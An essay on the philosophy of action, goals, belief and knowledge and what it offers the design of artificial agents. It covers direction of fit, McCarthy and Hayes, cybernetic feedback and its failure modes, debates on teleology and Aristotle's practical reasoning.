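# Action, goals, belief and knowledge: what the philosophical analysis of these concepts contributes to the design of artificial agents

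## The four concepts and why a machine designer meets them

Action, goal, belief and knowledge are four concepts people use to explain what someone does. Philosophers have studied them since antiquity. In the twentieth century, engineers and computer scientists began applying the same words to machines. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and two colleagues defined purpose in terms of feedback in 1943, and by the end of the 1950s researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) were designing programs meant to choose actions by reasoning from known facts. The technical meanings only partly overlap with the older ones, so a claim that a machine "wants" something can be true in one sense and doubtful in the other.

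The sentence "She took the umbrella because she believed it would rain and wanted to stay dry" involves three of the four concepts. Taking the umbrella is an action, something she did, whereas the wind turning it inside out would be something that happened to her. Staying dry is her goal, a condition that her behaviour is directed at bringing about or keeping (what "directed at" means is in dispute). She believed that it would rain, but the sentence doesn't show whether she knew it. She may have read a good forecast, or she may expect rain every Tuesday for no reason, and she takes the umbrella in either case.

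Suppose a delivery robot in a hospital rolls past the main lift and takes the service lift at the far end of the corridor. A nurse asks why. The engineer answers that the robot believed the main lift was out of order and had the goal of getting the medicine to the fourth floor. This explanation has the same form as the first, and the nurse can infer from it that the robot will change its route once someone corrects its information about the lift. The engineer could also have said that a database field for the main lift held the value 0 and that the route planner skips lifts with that value. Both answers may be correct. Philosophers and designers disagree about whether the answer about beliefs and goals is literally true or only a convenient way of putting the answer about the database.

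### Propositional attitudes and direction of fit

Believing and wanting are propositional attitudes, mental states directed at something that can be true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives their general form as "S A that P", where S is whoever has the attitude, A is the attitude and P is a sentence. A can vary while P stays the same, so the woman with the umbrella may believe, doubt, hope or fear that it will rain. She need not be thinking about the rain at the time. People rarely think about most of what they believe, for instance that they have heads, so a record that sits unused in a robot's memory is at least a candidate for a belief.

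Attitudes explain actions only in combination. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also believes that it will keep the water off and does not want to get wet. A person who enjoys the rain has the same belief and leaves the umbrella at home. Likewise, if the robot had the same record of the broken lift but a parcel for the ground floor, it would not go near either lift. An observer who sees only the behaviour can therefore always explain it by more than one pairing of belief and goal, which is a minor problem in everyday life but a serious one for anyone who wants to measure a machine's goals.

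Beliefs and goals differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. The standard illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical, but suppose both say "butter" and the basket contains margarine. The shopper has bought the wrong thing and should change what is in the basket; it would be absurd for him to change his list to "margarine" instead. The detective, however, should change his list, because he was supposed to record what the man bought. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) notes that the name "direction of fit" came later. A belief, like the detective's list, should match the world, while the world should come to match a goal, desire or intention.

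A programmer can meet the distinction between belief and goal in a single line of data. Suppose a robot's memory contains the line "parcel 17 is in room 12", but the parcel is actually in room 14. If the line belongs to the record of where things are, the program should overwrite it. If it belongs to the list of deliveries, the robot should move the parcel to room 12. The line is the same in both cases, and the difference lies in what the rest of the program does when it detects a mismatch. A programmer who confuses the two cases will get a robot that changes its delivery orders to match where the parcels already are, instead of moving the parcels.

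This distinction depends heavily on the word "should", which philosophers have found hard to replace with something less metaphorical. When a forecast of rain fails or a wish for rain is disappointed, it has not rained in either case, so the mismatch with the weather doesn't tell the two apart. One common proposal is to distinguish them by how they respond to evidence. A reasonable forecaster who sees a clear sky gives up the belief that it is raining, while a farmer under the same sky can go on wishing that it were. Some states also seem to have both directions at once. The philosopher Ruth Millikan's example is the honeybee's dance, which tells other bees where nectar is and also sends them to it. She thinks it unnecessary to credit those bees with a belief about the nectar, a separate desire for it and reasoning that joins the two. Very simple machines may also lack separate beliefs and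 desires, which would make them more like these bees than like the shopper.

### Philosophical analysis and engineering definition

An analysis of a concept states the conditions under which the concept applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) describes a strict form in which the conditions must be individually necessary (anything that fails one falls outside the concept) and jointly sufficient (anything that meets them all falls under it). Philosophers test a proposed analysis on cases, most of them invented. One proposal is that knowing something is simply believing it and being right. Suppose William tosses a coin and firmly believes, for no particular reason, that it will land tails, and it does. His belief was true, but a lucky guess is not knowledge, so the two conditions are not sufficient. The usual next step is to add a third condition,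 that the belief be justified, and then look for a counterexample to the new analysis.

Invented cases count because an analysis is meant to hold in every possible case, not just those that have occurred. This standard is high, and no analysis of knowledge has won wide acceptance. Some philosophers who study knowledge now reject the assumption that it can be analysed at all. According to *Conceptual analysis*, an overview on PhilPapers, a database of philosophical literature, almost every element of the method is controversial, but the method still guides a considerable amount of research.

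An engineer who defines "belief" for a program decides what the word will stand for there, perhaps a sentence in a certain database, and the definition is good if the program works. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, called this attitude the designer stance. In *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy*, McCarthy (2006) explains that the designer asks what kinds of knowledge and belief a system needs to behave intelligently and how to build them in, whereas philosophers have generally asked what knowledge and belief are. One of his examples is the blocks world, a toy domain in which a robot arm stacks blocks. The formula On(x, y) means that block x is on block y. Its designers did not have to analyse the concept "on" before using it. The notation cannot express that one block lies partly on another, but this does no harm as long as the program never puts a block in that position.

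A program's simplified concepts do harm when it is used in a wider range of circumstances. MYCIN, a program from the 1970s that recommended treatments for bacterial infections, had terms for diseases, symptoms and drugs but none for different patients or for events in time, so a doctor could not tell it that the previous patient with the same symptoms had died. Such failures make philosophers' far-fetched cases seem more relevant to design, because a program may later receive input that its definitions don't cover. McCarthy nevertheless did not think designers should wait for complete analyses. He pointed out that climbers definitely reached the top of Mount Everest in 1953, though nobody can say exactly which rock and ice make up the mountain. He counted "x believes y" among the concepts that people use successfully without an agreed definition. For such concepts, he suggested stating some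 necessary conditions and, separately, some sufficient ones, without trying to find conditions that are both.

### McCarthy and Hayes on why AI needs philosophy

The blocks-world programs and MYCIN needed little philosophy because people had decided in advance what the programs would have to deal with. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) considered a program that has to act intelligently in the world at large. Such a program must interpret its inputs, such as camera images or typed sentences, as information about something, and for that it needs a general representation of the world. Its designer must decide what the representation covers besides physical objects (goals, for instance, and states of knowledge), how observations change it, what the program can find out about its own state, and what notation to use. Through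 these decisions, a view of what knowledge is and how one obtains it is built into the code, even if the designer has never studied philosophy.

McCarthy and Hayes split intelligence into two parts. The epistemological part represents the world so that the solutions to problems follow from the facts expressed in it. The heuristic part finds the solution and decides what to do. In the hospital robot, the epistemological part has to contain facts from which it follows that the service lift will get the medicine to the ward, and the heuristic part has to pick out that route among the many possible ones. If the robot's language cannot express that a lift is out of order, no amount of search will make up for it. To isolate the epistemological part, McCarthy and Hayes imagined a "Missouri program", with the motto "Show me", that never looks for a plan. A person gives it a proof that a certain strategy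 will achieve a goal, and the program checks the steps and, if they are correct, carries out the strategy. They judged that most research up to then had gone into the heuristic part.

They also set a test for representations that has no close counterpart in the search for necessary and sufficient conditions. A representation is "epistemologically adequate", in their term, if a person or machine can use it in practice to express the facts they actually have. Describing a gas by the position and velocity of every molecule is excellent for deriving general laws, but nobody ever has that information about even one molecule. People know the pressure and temperature of a sample instead. A description of the world as particles and forces also fails the test, because nobody can use it in practice to express even a simple fact such as that John is at home.

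McCarthy and Hayes thought philosophy could help a machine designer even though philosophers had not reached agreement in 2,500 years. They argued that anyone who sets out to write the program has already assumed a great deal: that the physical world exists and contains intelligent people, that the senses provide information about it, and that common sense and science are both roughly right. These assumptions make most philosophy irrelevant, and the rest must meet a stricter standard of definiteness. A theory of knowledge "must be rejected as too vague" if it does not allow someone, at least in principle, to construct a program that seeks knowledge in accordance with it. McCarthy and Hayes tried to meet this standard themselves, with a formal definition of what an agent "can" do and a more tentative set of conditions for calling a machine's state a belief.

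This is a useful demand on philosophers, but it needs careful reading. The condition that one can know only what is true is definite, but a program can apply it to its own beliefs only by collecting more evidence. Somebody outside the program can also apply it, and McCarthy and Hayes proposed to test their philosophical system this way, by comparing the program's beliefs with their own observations and knowledge. So a condition may belong in a theory of knowledge and help a designer evaluate a machine, even if the machine could not follow it as an instruction.

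In *What has AI in Common with Philosophy?*, McCarthy (1996) still maintained that a program with human-level intelligence must have a concept of knowledge built in, but he found no philosophical system defined well enough to serve as the basis of a usable program. He also granted that most AI work required no philosophy, because the designer "does the philosophy in advance" and builds a restricted representation into the program. That narrows his 1969 argument to systems that must operate independently and have a view of the world. He nevertheless listed philosophical work that had already helped AI, including the study of speech acts by J. L. Austin and John Searle, Paul Grice's account of what speakers convey beyond their literal words, and modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility.

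McCarthy and Hayes allowed one exception to their argument. Someone might simulate natural selection by mutating computer programs in a demanding environment until intelligence evolved, and so create an artificial intelligence without understanding it or solving any of the philosophical problems. They wrote that this method had had no substantial success but might still work. They thought it dangerous, since a program whose intelligence its designer did not understand "might get out of control". They were equally sceptical of researchers who treated intelligence as the ability to predict how a sequence continues. A spectator who predicts a football game well foresees that a tiring team will start to fumble, not every play of light and shadow on the field. A machine that received raw experience as one long sequence would first have to find the right way to encode it, which they considered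 harder than anything these researchers were prepared to attempt.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, nevertheless begin with training in this kind of prediction. The sequences are text, in which human writers have already done much of the encoding. A match report, for example, mentions that the team is tired but leaves out the light and shadow. Although the training is not simulated evolution, nobody writes a language model's beliefs or goals into it sentence by sentence. To that extent, its developers are in the position that McCarthy and Hayes described as the exception, and they have to find out afterwards what they have made.

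### Language models, activations and probes

A language model is a neural network, a system of simple units in layers, joined by connections of adjustable strength. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes how developers train one in two stages. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the connections over a vast body of text so that the network gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). In posttraining, developers train the network further on examples of good answers and on human rankings of its responses, so that it follows instructions and holds a conversation. When the finished model processes a text, each layer computes a pattern of numbers, called activations, which researchers can record. A probe is a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from the activations, for example whether the subject of a sentence is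 singular or plural. If the probe is accurate on sentences it was not trained on, the information is present in the network, but the network may not use it. To show that it does, researchers have to intervene, for instance by erasing the information about number and checking whether the model now continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" instead of "are". Millière and Buckner report an experiment of this kind in which the erasure impaired subject-verb agreement, which is good evidence that the model had been relying on that information.

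## Having a goal: purpose before and after feedback control

The hard part of defining a goal is saying what makes behaviour "directed at" it. Rain always reaches the ground, but nobody thinks its fall is directed at getting there. Philosophers call the study of ends and purposes teleology, a word Christian Wolff coined in 1728, although the subject is much older. Explaining behaviour by its purpose has always raised a problem about time, because the purpose lies in the future. The woman with the umbrella takes it at breakfast in order to be dry at noon. At breakfast her dryness at noon does not exist yet, and it never will if the umbrella blows away, so it can hardly be what causes her to take the umbrella.

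### Final causes and fixed ends

Aristotle distinguished four kinds of answer to the question of why a thing comes to be. For a bronze statue, the material cause is the bronze, the formal cause is the shape, the efficient cause is the sculptor's work and the final cause is the sculptor's purpose. According to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990), most scholars think that "explanatory factor" translates Aristotle's term better than "cause", and an explanatory factor need not act on anything. Later readers understood the final cause as a cause in the modern sense, one that would have to act before it existed. The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel called the belief that future events bring themselves about "a species of superstition".

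Aristotle and, much later, Immanuel Kant also contrasted living things with artefacts. A knife is for cutting because somebody made it or uses it for that, whereas a plant grows and repairs itself by its own activity. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, calls the knife's purpose extrinsic and the plant's intrinsic, and argues that much twentieth-century thinking about goals went wrong because it lost sight of this distinction.

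In 1890 the psychologist William James described how an observer can recognise purpose from behaviour. *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior* quotes his comparison between Romeo and iron filings near a magnet. With nothing in the way, the filings move straight to the magnet and Romeo goes straight to Juliet. If a card covers the magnet, the filings stay pressed against it, but if a wall separates the lovers, Romeo climbs it or finds another way round. Similarly, air bubbles stay trapped under an upturned jar of water, but a frog swims down again and out under the rim. James called such flexibility "the fixed end, the varying means" and took it to be the mark of a mind. But the test requires only an obstacle and an observer, so one can also apply it to a machine.

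In *Outline of Psychology* (1923), the British psychologist William McDougall turned the contrast into a list of observable marks. Purposeful movement persists after the stimulus that started it has gone, changes direction when something blocks it, and stops once a particular change in the situation has come about. The stopping helps an observer to distinguish the goal from the behaviour's other effects. Suppose a dog scratches at a door, pushes it and barks until someone lets it in, then lies down on the rug. The dog also made noise and damaged the paint, but it stopped when it was inside, which suggests that getting inside was its goal.

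Edward Tolman, an American behaviourist, wanted to keep such marks of purpose without McDougall's appeals to inner striving. He described behaviour by what it achieves ("a rat running a maze") rather than by the muscles involved. *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior* recounts an experiment by his student D. A. Macfarlane, who trained rats to swim through a maze to a box of food and then put in a raised floor, so that they had to wade. Wading required quite different movements, but after a single run to get used to the floor the rats did as well as before. They had learned where the food was and how to get to it, not just a sequence of swimming strokes.

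Tolman at first held that he could see purpose in the behaviour itself. As Nahas recounts, Tolman's student Zing-Yang Kuo objected that Tolman was inferring it, and Tolman conceded this but insisted that an inferred purpose could still be objective. The disagreement matters because an observer who can see purpose in behaviour never needs to look inside the animal or machine, whereas if purpose is inferred, something inside must make the inference right or wrong.

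### The 1943 classification

During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device for aiming anti-aircraft guns. It had to predict from tracking data where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but according to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the difference between a present state and an intended one. The two men and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth developed this idea into a general scheme, and their account of it became a founding document of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

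Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, start from a very wide definition. Behaviour is any change in a thing, relative to its surroundings, that an observer can detect from outside. They deliberately ignore what the thing is made of and how it works inside. Then they divide behaviour, step by step:

- Behaviour is active if the thing itself supplies the energy for it, and passive if the energy comes from elsewhere, as it does for a thrown stone or a soaring bird.
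- Active behaviour is purposeful if one may interpret it as directed to a goal, and otherwise random. A goal is a final condition in which the thing reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event.
- Purposeful behaviour involves feedback if signals from the goal modify it along the way. A snake's strike does not, because it is over before any news of the frog could change it.
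- Feedback behaviour is predictive if it runs ahead of the present signal. An amoeba merely follows a source, but a cat runs to where the mouse is going to be.

Predictions differ in order. A cat chasing a mouse makes a first-order prediction, because it has to predict only the mouse's path. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target makes a second-order prediction, because they have to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. Shooting with a bow or a sling requires prediction of a higher order. An animal's senses also limit what it can predict. A bloodhound on a trail doesn't predict, since it can learn from a smell where to go but not when. Rosenblueth and colleagues suspected that one difference between people and other mammals might be the order of prediction that their nervous systems allow.

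A clock fails their test even though somebody designed it for a purpose, because its orderly movement is not directed at any final condition. James's obstacle shows the difference. If someone pushes the minute hand back ten minutes, the clock stays ten minutes slow, whereas a target-seeking torpedo that a current has pushed off course turns back towards the ship. The torpedo therefore passes the test and is, in their terms, "intrinsically purposeful". A gun fails for the same reason as the ordinary clock, but a modern clock that corrects itself using a radio time signal would presumably pass.

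The scheme counts the snake's strike as purposeful without feedback, which is hard to reconcile with the statement a few lines earlier that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. Nahas suggests that a signal from the goal must at least start the movement, even where it cannot steer it. The phrase "may be interpreted" is more troubling. A purpose that depends on interpretation seems to belong partly to the observer, but Rosenblueth and colleagues also call the purpose of a voluntary act a physiological fact. They point out that someone who lifts a glass of water chooses to drink and does not command particular muscles to contract. This is plausible, but it rests on what happens inside the person, which the method was supposed to leave out.

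Many of these ideas had been circulating for decades. Steam engines had governors in the nineteenth century. The Harvard philosopher Ralph Barton Perry was discussing thermostats as possible cases of purpose in 1917, and his colleague Edwin Holt had imagined a swimming creature with a light-sensitive spot on each side, each wired to the opposite fin, so that it would steer itself towards a lamp. Wiener attended courses at Harvard when both men taught there. Nahas nevertheless considers the evidence that they influenced the 1943 scheme limited and circumstantial, and Wiener wrote to the biologist J. B. S. Haldane in 1942 that no behaviourist had ever really understood the possibilities of behaviour. On Pickering's account, the 1943 scheme was new because it applied one analysis to machines, animals and people alike.

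### Negative feedback in numbers

In negative feedback, a mechanism receives information about the result of its action, compares that result with the goal, and acts to reduce the difference. Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics* describes this as a circular causal loop, in which the effect of each action shapes the next. A thermostat, for example, switches the heating on when the room gets too cold and off when it has warmed up.

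A little arithmetic shows why such a loop can fail. Suppose a machine measures its distance from the goal, the error e, and moves towards the goal by k times that distance, where k is called the gain. The next error is then e − ke, or (1 − k)e. The following results show how an initial error of 10 changes with different gains.

| Step | k = 0.5 | k = 1.5 | k = 2 | k = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
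| 1 | 5 | −5 | −10 | −12 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 1.25 | −1.25 | −10 | −17.28 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 10 | 20.74 |

A minus sign means that the machine has gone past the goal. With any gain between 0 and 2 the error shrinks, although above 1 the machine overshoots every time on the way. At exactly 2 it swings back and forth for ever. At 2.2 the swings grow, even though every single correction goes in the right direction. The corrections are simply too large. (A gain below 0 would move the machine away from the goal from the start, which is positive feedback.)

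Delayed measurements cause similar damage. With a gain of 1.2 and up-to-date measurements, the error shrinks quickly, from 10 to −2 to 0.4. If the machine instead corrects each time for the error it measured one step earlier, the errors are 10, 10, −2, −14, −11.6, 5.2, 19.1, and the swings keep growing. By the time a correction arrives, the machine may have crossed to the other side of the goal, and the correction then pushes it further away.

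Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine of this kind. It steers towards a moving light, overshoots badly, receives an even stronger signal to turn back, overshoots by more, and eventually misses the light. They attribute this to feedback that has too little damping and turns positive at certain frequencies of oscillation. They then compare the machine to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain. He seems normal at rest, but when he carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, until the water spills. Wiener had reasoned from the machine to this patient. He asked Rosenblueth whether there was a disorder in which people overshoot when they reach for something, and Rosenblueth immediately told him that there was one, called purpose tremor. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggest that the main function of the cerebellum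 is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. Unlike most analyses of purpose, their comparison produced a hypothesis that physiologists could test.

The feedback account also dealt with the old problem of how a future goal could cause present behaviour. The rule for the next error uses only the gain and errors that the machine has already measured. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that teleology had fallen into disrepute mainly because people took it to require a cause that comes after its effect, and that scientists, in rejecting this idea, had wrongly rejected purpose as well. On their definition, a system can be both teleological and fully deterministic. This helped designers because "Make it pursue the target" became a specification they could meet with a sensor, a motor and a suitable value of k, and they could calculate in advance when the pursuit would fail.

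### The Holy Grail and the empty mousehole

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected to almost every step of the 1943 account. Some of the objections are about wording. Under the 1943 definition, a perfectly still object "behaves" if other things move around it, and the crucial word "correlation" is never defined. A more serious objection is that if a goal is a relation to another object, that object has to exist, yet the knights who searched for the Holy Grail had a goal even though there was no Grail. Nahas reports this case and a second, the growth of an organism towards an adult form that does not exist yet.

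Perry had seen the difficulty in 1918. Someone hunting for a pin is not responding to any particular pin, and may keep hunting even if there is no pin in the house. He concluded that the thing sought may be only hypothetical, like the key that would fit a lock but that nobody has made. This answer is sensible, but it means an observer can no longer point to the goal in the world.

In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950), Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to a critic who, they remarked, seemed to object emphatically to almost everything in their earlier paper. They still insisted that one must recognise purpose from the nature of the act, not from the structure of whatever performs it. They also widened their scheme to include passive purposeful behaviour, such as that of a magnetic compass. This is consistent, but it creates a serious problem, because a compass needle is much like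 James's iron filings, which were supposed to be the clear case of something without a purpose.

In a reply the same year, Taylor proposed that behaviour is purposive if the agent desires something and believes, perhaps without ever thinking about it, that the behaviour will help bring it about. This explains how the knights' search can be purposive, since a person can desire the Grail and believe in it whether or not it exists. But to give a machine a purpose, a designer would now have to know how to build a machine that has a desire and a belief.

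Israel Scheffler raised two objections in "Thoughts on Teleology" (1959). One again concerns a missing goal object, but this time the example is an animal. A cat may crouch in front of a mousehole with no mouse inside. It receives no signals from a mouse and will reach no final condition with one, but it is plainly waiting for a mouse. This case is hard to dismiss as a peculiarity of human beings and their legends.

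Scheffler's other objection is that several goals may fit the same behaviour. When a torpedo that steers by sound hits a ship, it reaches a definite relation to the ship, the propeller, the source of the noise and a certain patch of sea, and any of these could have been its goal. An experiment can rule some of them out. If the crew tows a noise-maker behind the ship and the torpedo goes for that, it was steering towards the noise and not the ship. But some conditions always occur together, and observation cannot show which of them is the goal. The experiment also leaves an awkward choice about how to describe the result. The engineer who built the torpedo will say that its goal is to hit ships and that the noise-maker deceived it, while someone who knows only the behaviour has no reason to speak of deception.

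### Serving a purpose and having one

The philosopher Hans Jonas made a different complaint in 1953. He thought that cybernetics confused serving a purpose with having one. As Nahas sets out his argument, when a pilot steers a ship with the help of instruments, we would say that the purpose is the pilot's, not that of the pilot and ship together. If a steering mechanism replaces the pilot, the cyberneticians must locate the purpose in the sensor, the rudder and the connection between them, but for Jonas nothing in that arrangement cares where the ship goes. The pilot himself is more than a loop from eye to hand, since he holds the course as a means to something else. If he is merely following orders, the feedback description fits him quite well, but then one has to ask about the purposes of whoever gave the orders, and so on until one reaches somebody who has purposes of his own.

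Jonas believed that living things have such ends because their existence depends on what they do. An organism dies unless it keeps exchanging matter with its surroundings, whereas a stone continues to exist without doing anything.

The robot "tortoises" that the physiologist Grey Walter built in 1948 and 1949 are a good test of this view. According to Asaro, they wandered until their batteries ran low, then sought light, which led them to a lit hutch where they recharged. This is a kind of self-maintenance. Jonas could reply that a tortoise with a flat battery is not dead, because someone can carry it to the hutch to recharge. This reply seems to show that the tortoises are not alive, but it is less clear that it shows they have no goals. People sometimes pursue goals that they know will kill them, so having a goal cannot simply be striving to stay in existence.

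Jonas's argument conflates two questions that a designer would do better to keep separate: where a goal comes from, and whether the behaviour is directed at anything. The torpedo's goal certainly comes from its makers, but that doesn't seem to affect whether its behaviour is directed at something. A soldier who takes a bridge under orders is directed at the bridge just as much as one who thought of it himself. Jonas's point about failure is stronger: the tremor is a failure for the patient because the patient is trying to drink. Similarly, the column in the table above that runs from 10 to −12 to 14.4 shows a failure only if the error was supposed to reach zero. Observing a machine's behaviour isn't enough to establish that standard, so it has to come from somewhere else.

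### Four repairs

Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, observed that the critics had mostly attacked the word "teleological" and the refusal to examine a system's internal workings, while accepting the idea of feedback more or less on intuition. Philosophers who wanted to save the approach tried to specify more exactly which kind of system it applied to. They all considered what the system would do in other circumstances, as well as what it actually does.

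In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Gerd Sommerhoff proposed the idea of directive correlation, in which the response and the surroundings vary together, over a range of starting conditions, in just the way the goal requires. An anti-aircraft gun is an example. The aircraft's position when the gun is aimed affects both where the aircraft will be five seconds later and where the shell will be. If the aircraft had been somewhere else, both would have been different, and the shell would still have hit it. A lucky shot lacks this correlation, because it would have missed if the aircraft had been a little to the left.

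In *Scientific Explanation* (1953), R. B. Braithwaite made plasticity the central idea in his account of goal-directed behaviour. On this account, behaviour is directed at a goal if it can reach that goal by different causal chains in different circumstances, and the wider the range of circumstances, the more plastic it is. This keeps James's idea of a fixed end pursued by varying means but drops his appeal to the mind. It helps explain how a cat waiting at an empty mousehole can have a goal, because the cat's tactics would succeed in many other circumstances. It doesn't explain how the knights could have the Grail as their goal, because no circumstances in the actual world would have put it within their reach.

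Nagel required both plasticity and persistence, the capacity to make up for disturbances. His standard example was the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 per cent because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it at rates that change with the level. Bedau describes the problems with this account in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. A marble in a bowl has both features, since it rolls to the bottom from any side and returns if nudged, but nobody thinks it has a goal. Nagel therefore added that independent variables must govern the system. Bedau's counterexample is a pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature. It has an extra independent variable but still no goal. Requiring two independent restoring forces doesn't help either, because a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet beneath it has two such forces and no goal.

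Nagel's last version concerned how the system is put together. If the governor is disconnected from a steam engine, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the governor's arms, because only the construction linked the two, not a law of nature. Bedau replies that one can "disconnect" the marble too, by smashing the bowl. I think a good answer from a defender of Nagel would run as follows.

Smashing the bowl removes the force that returns the marble to the bottom, whereas the disconnected governor still has arms that spread or fall, and they now give a false reading of the engine's speed. A candle held under a thermostat's sensor can also produce a false reading, so that the heating stays off and the room gets cold. The marble has no separate part that registers its position, so nothing in it can give a false reading.

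Bedau himself concludes instead that the marble is not goal-directed because its behaviour does nobody any good. If an animal had the marble and bowl as an organ of balance, or a surveyor used them to test whether a surface was steady, the marble's movements would be part of something goal-directed, although the physics would be the same. These examples are persuasive, but it seems wrong to require that every goal-directed machine benefit someone. A torpedo that circles back and homes in on the submarine that fired it benefits no one, but the crew would still have good reason to treat it as directed at them.

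Larry Wright explained goals by the history of the behaviour. In *The Case Against Teleological Reductionism* he had complained of an "almost paranoid suspicion of teleological concepts" among empiricist philosophers, and *Teleological Explanations* (1976) gave a formula that keeps the teleology. A thing does B for the sake of G if B tends to bring about G, and B occurs because it tends to bring about G. A cat waits at mouseholes because waiting there tends to produce mice, and this is true even on a day when the hole is empty. The formula's "because" can be read in two ways. If it means only that the behaviour would have been different had something else led to G, the marble again counts as having a goal, since it would have rolled the other way had the bottom of the bowl been on the other side. The marble is excluded if "because" means that learning, natural selection or a designer produced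 the behaviour on account of its results. But then a perfect copy of a torpedo that came together by accident in a scrapyard would have no goal either, however accurately it chased ships.

### Goals that are represented but absent

The search for the Grail remains a problem for all four repairs, because there was no Grail and no tendency to reach one. But the knights had an idea of the Grail. They could have recognised it if they had found it, and they could give up the search when they stopped believing in it. A definition that mentions only inputs and outputs cannot include such an idea.

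Engineers had already built a modest version of a goal into their machines. Rosenblueth and colleagues write of signals from the goal, which suits a torpedo that steers by the noise of a ship, because the ship exists and emits the signal. It doesn't suit a thermostat. When the dial is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 15, the signal comes from the room at 15 degrees, and the mechanism compares it with the setting. No signal can come from the room at 20 degrees, because the room isn't at that temperature yet. If the boiler is broken, the room will never reach 20 degrees, but the setting stays the same. The setting has the direction of fit of a goal, because when it and the room's temperature differ, the heating should change the room to match the setting.

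This does not settle whether we can say that the thermostat wants a warm room or believes that the room is cold. Its dial can represent only temperatures, and the thermostat can do only one thing about them. A system that plans by reasoning from a goal to the means of achieving it needs a way to describe a condition that does not yet exist and to tell which of its possible actions would lead to it.

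## Acting intelligently: reasoning from ends to means, and acting without it

Planning of this kind is a form of practical reasoning, reasoning that ends in an action or a decision to act rather than a conclusion about what is true. Aristotle described it in the fourth century BC, and in 1959 three American researchers described a computer program that works in much the same way. Yet people do many things intelligently without planning them first. The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that this must be so, because planning is itself something that people do well or badly. Some engineers later built robots that did not plan at all.

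### Aristotle on deliberation

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle limits deliberation to things that people can bring about themselves and whose outcome is uncertain. Nobody deliberates about the solstices, and no Spartan deliberates about the best constitution for the Scythians. People also don't deliberate about how to write the letters of the alphabet, because they have no doubt how to write them. They deliberate more about navigation than about gymnastics, because navigation is a less exact art.

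The end stays fixed during deliberation. A doctor deliberates about how to heal a patient, not about whether to. If several means would work, he looks for the easiest and best. If there is only one, he considers what further means would bring it about, and so on until he reaches something he can do. He discovers this step last but carries it out first. If he reaches a step that is impossible, for example because he needs money and can't get any, he gives up. What his friends could do for him counts as possible.

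Aristotle compares this process to the analysis of a geometrical construction. Suppose someone wants to draw a square with its corners on a given circle. She imagines the square already drawn and notices that its diagonals are perpendicular diameters of the circle. To get them, she needs one diameter and a perpendicular through the centre, and she can draw a diameter straight away. She then carries out the steps in reverse, from the diameter to the square.

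It is hard to say what makes such reasoning correct. Thomason (2016), in *The Formalization of Practical Reasoning*, discusses a medical example that the philosopher Anthony Kenny took from Aristotle's *Metaphysics*. A doctor wants to heal a man. Balancing the man's humours would heal him, heating him would balance his humours, and rubbing him would heat him, so the doctor rubs him. In ordinary logic, the premises are P, Q → P, R → Q and S → R, and the conclusion is S. This argument is invalid because the conditionals go from means to end, while the doctor reasons from end to means. A hot bath might also heat the man, and the same form of argument would support harmful ways of heating him, such as setting fire to the bed.

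Philosophers have tried to repair the inference by adding premises. Walton's *Goal-Based Reasoning for Argumentation* gives an example from Georg Henrik von Wright, in which someone wants to make a hut habitable and it will not become habitable unless he heats it, so he must heat it. Because the means is necessary, the bath and the burning bed are no longer a problem. Most means are not necessary, however, and for these Robert Audi adds the premises that no other way is preferable and that there is no sufficient reason against this one. These premises rule out the burning bed, but a person can rarely be sure that they are true, so Walton treats practical inferences as fallible, meaning that an agent that learns something new may have to change its mind. To choose a good plan, a program therefore needs a way to compare the plans it finds, as well as a goal, some facts about what causes what,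 and the ability to reason backwards.

Deliberation also has to stop somewhere in the other direction. For Aristotle, we tell by perception whether the thing on the table is bread and whether it has been properly baked. Someone who deliberated about everything would "have to go on to infinity".

### The practical syllogism

Aristotle's *On the Motion of Animals* addresses the related question of why thinking sometimes leads to action and sometimes doesn't. It compares action to the conclusion of a syllogism, an argument with two premises. One premise concerns something good and the other something possible. For example, a man needs a covering, and a cloak is a covering, so he needs a cloak. He ought to make what he needs, so he makes a cloak. Walton points out that these are two inferences, since the conclusion that he needs a cloak becomes a premise for making one. If making the cloak first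 requires something else, such as cloth, the man begins with that.

Aristotle insists that the conclusion is an action, provided that nothing prevents it. This makes sense if the man sets to work at once, but people also reason in the evening about what to do in the morning. Thomason therefore prefers to treat the conclusion as the expression of an intention, which the man can have before he buys the cloth.

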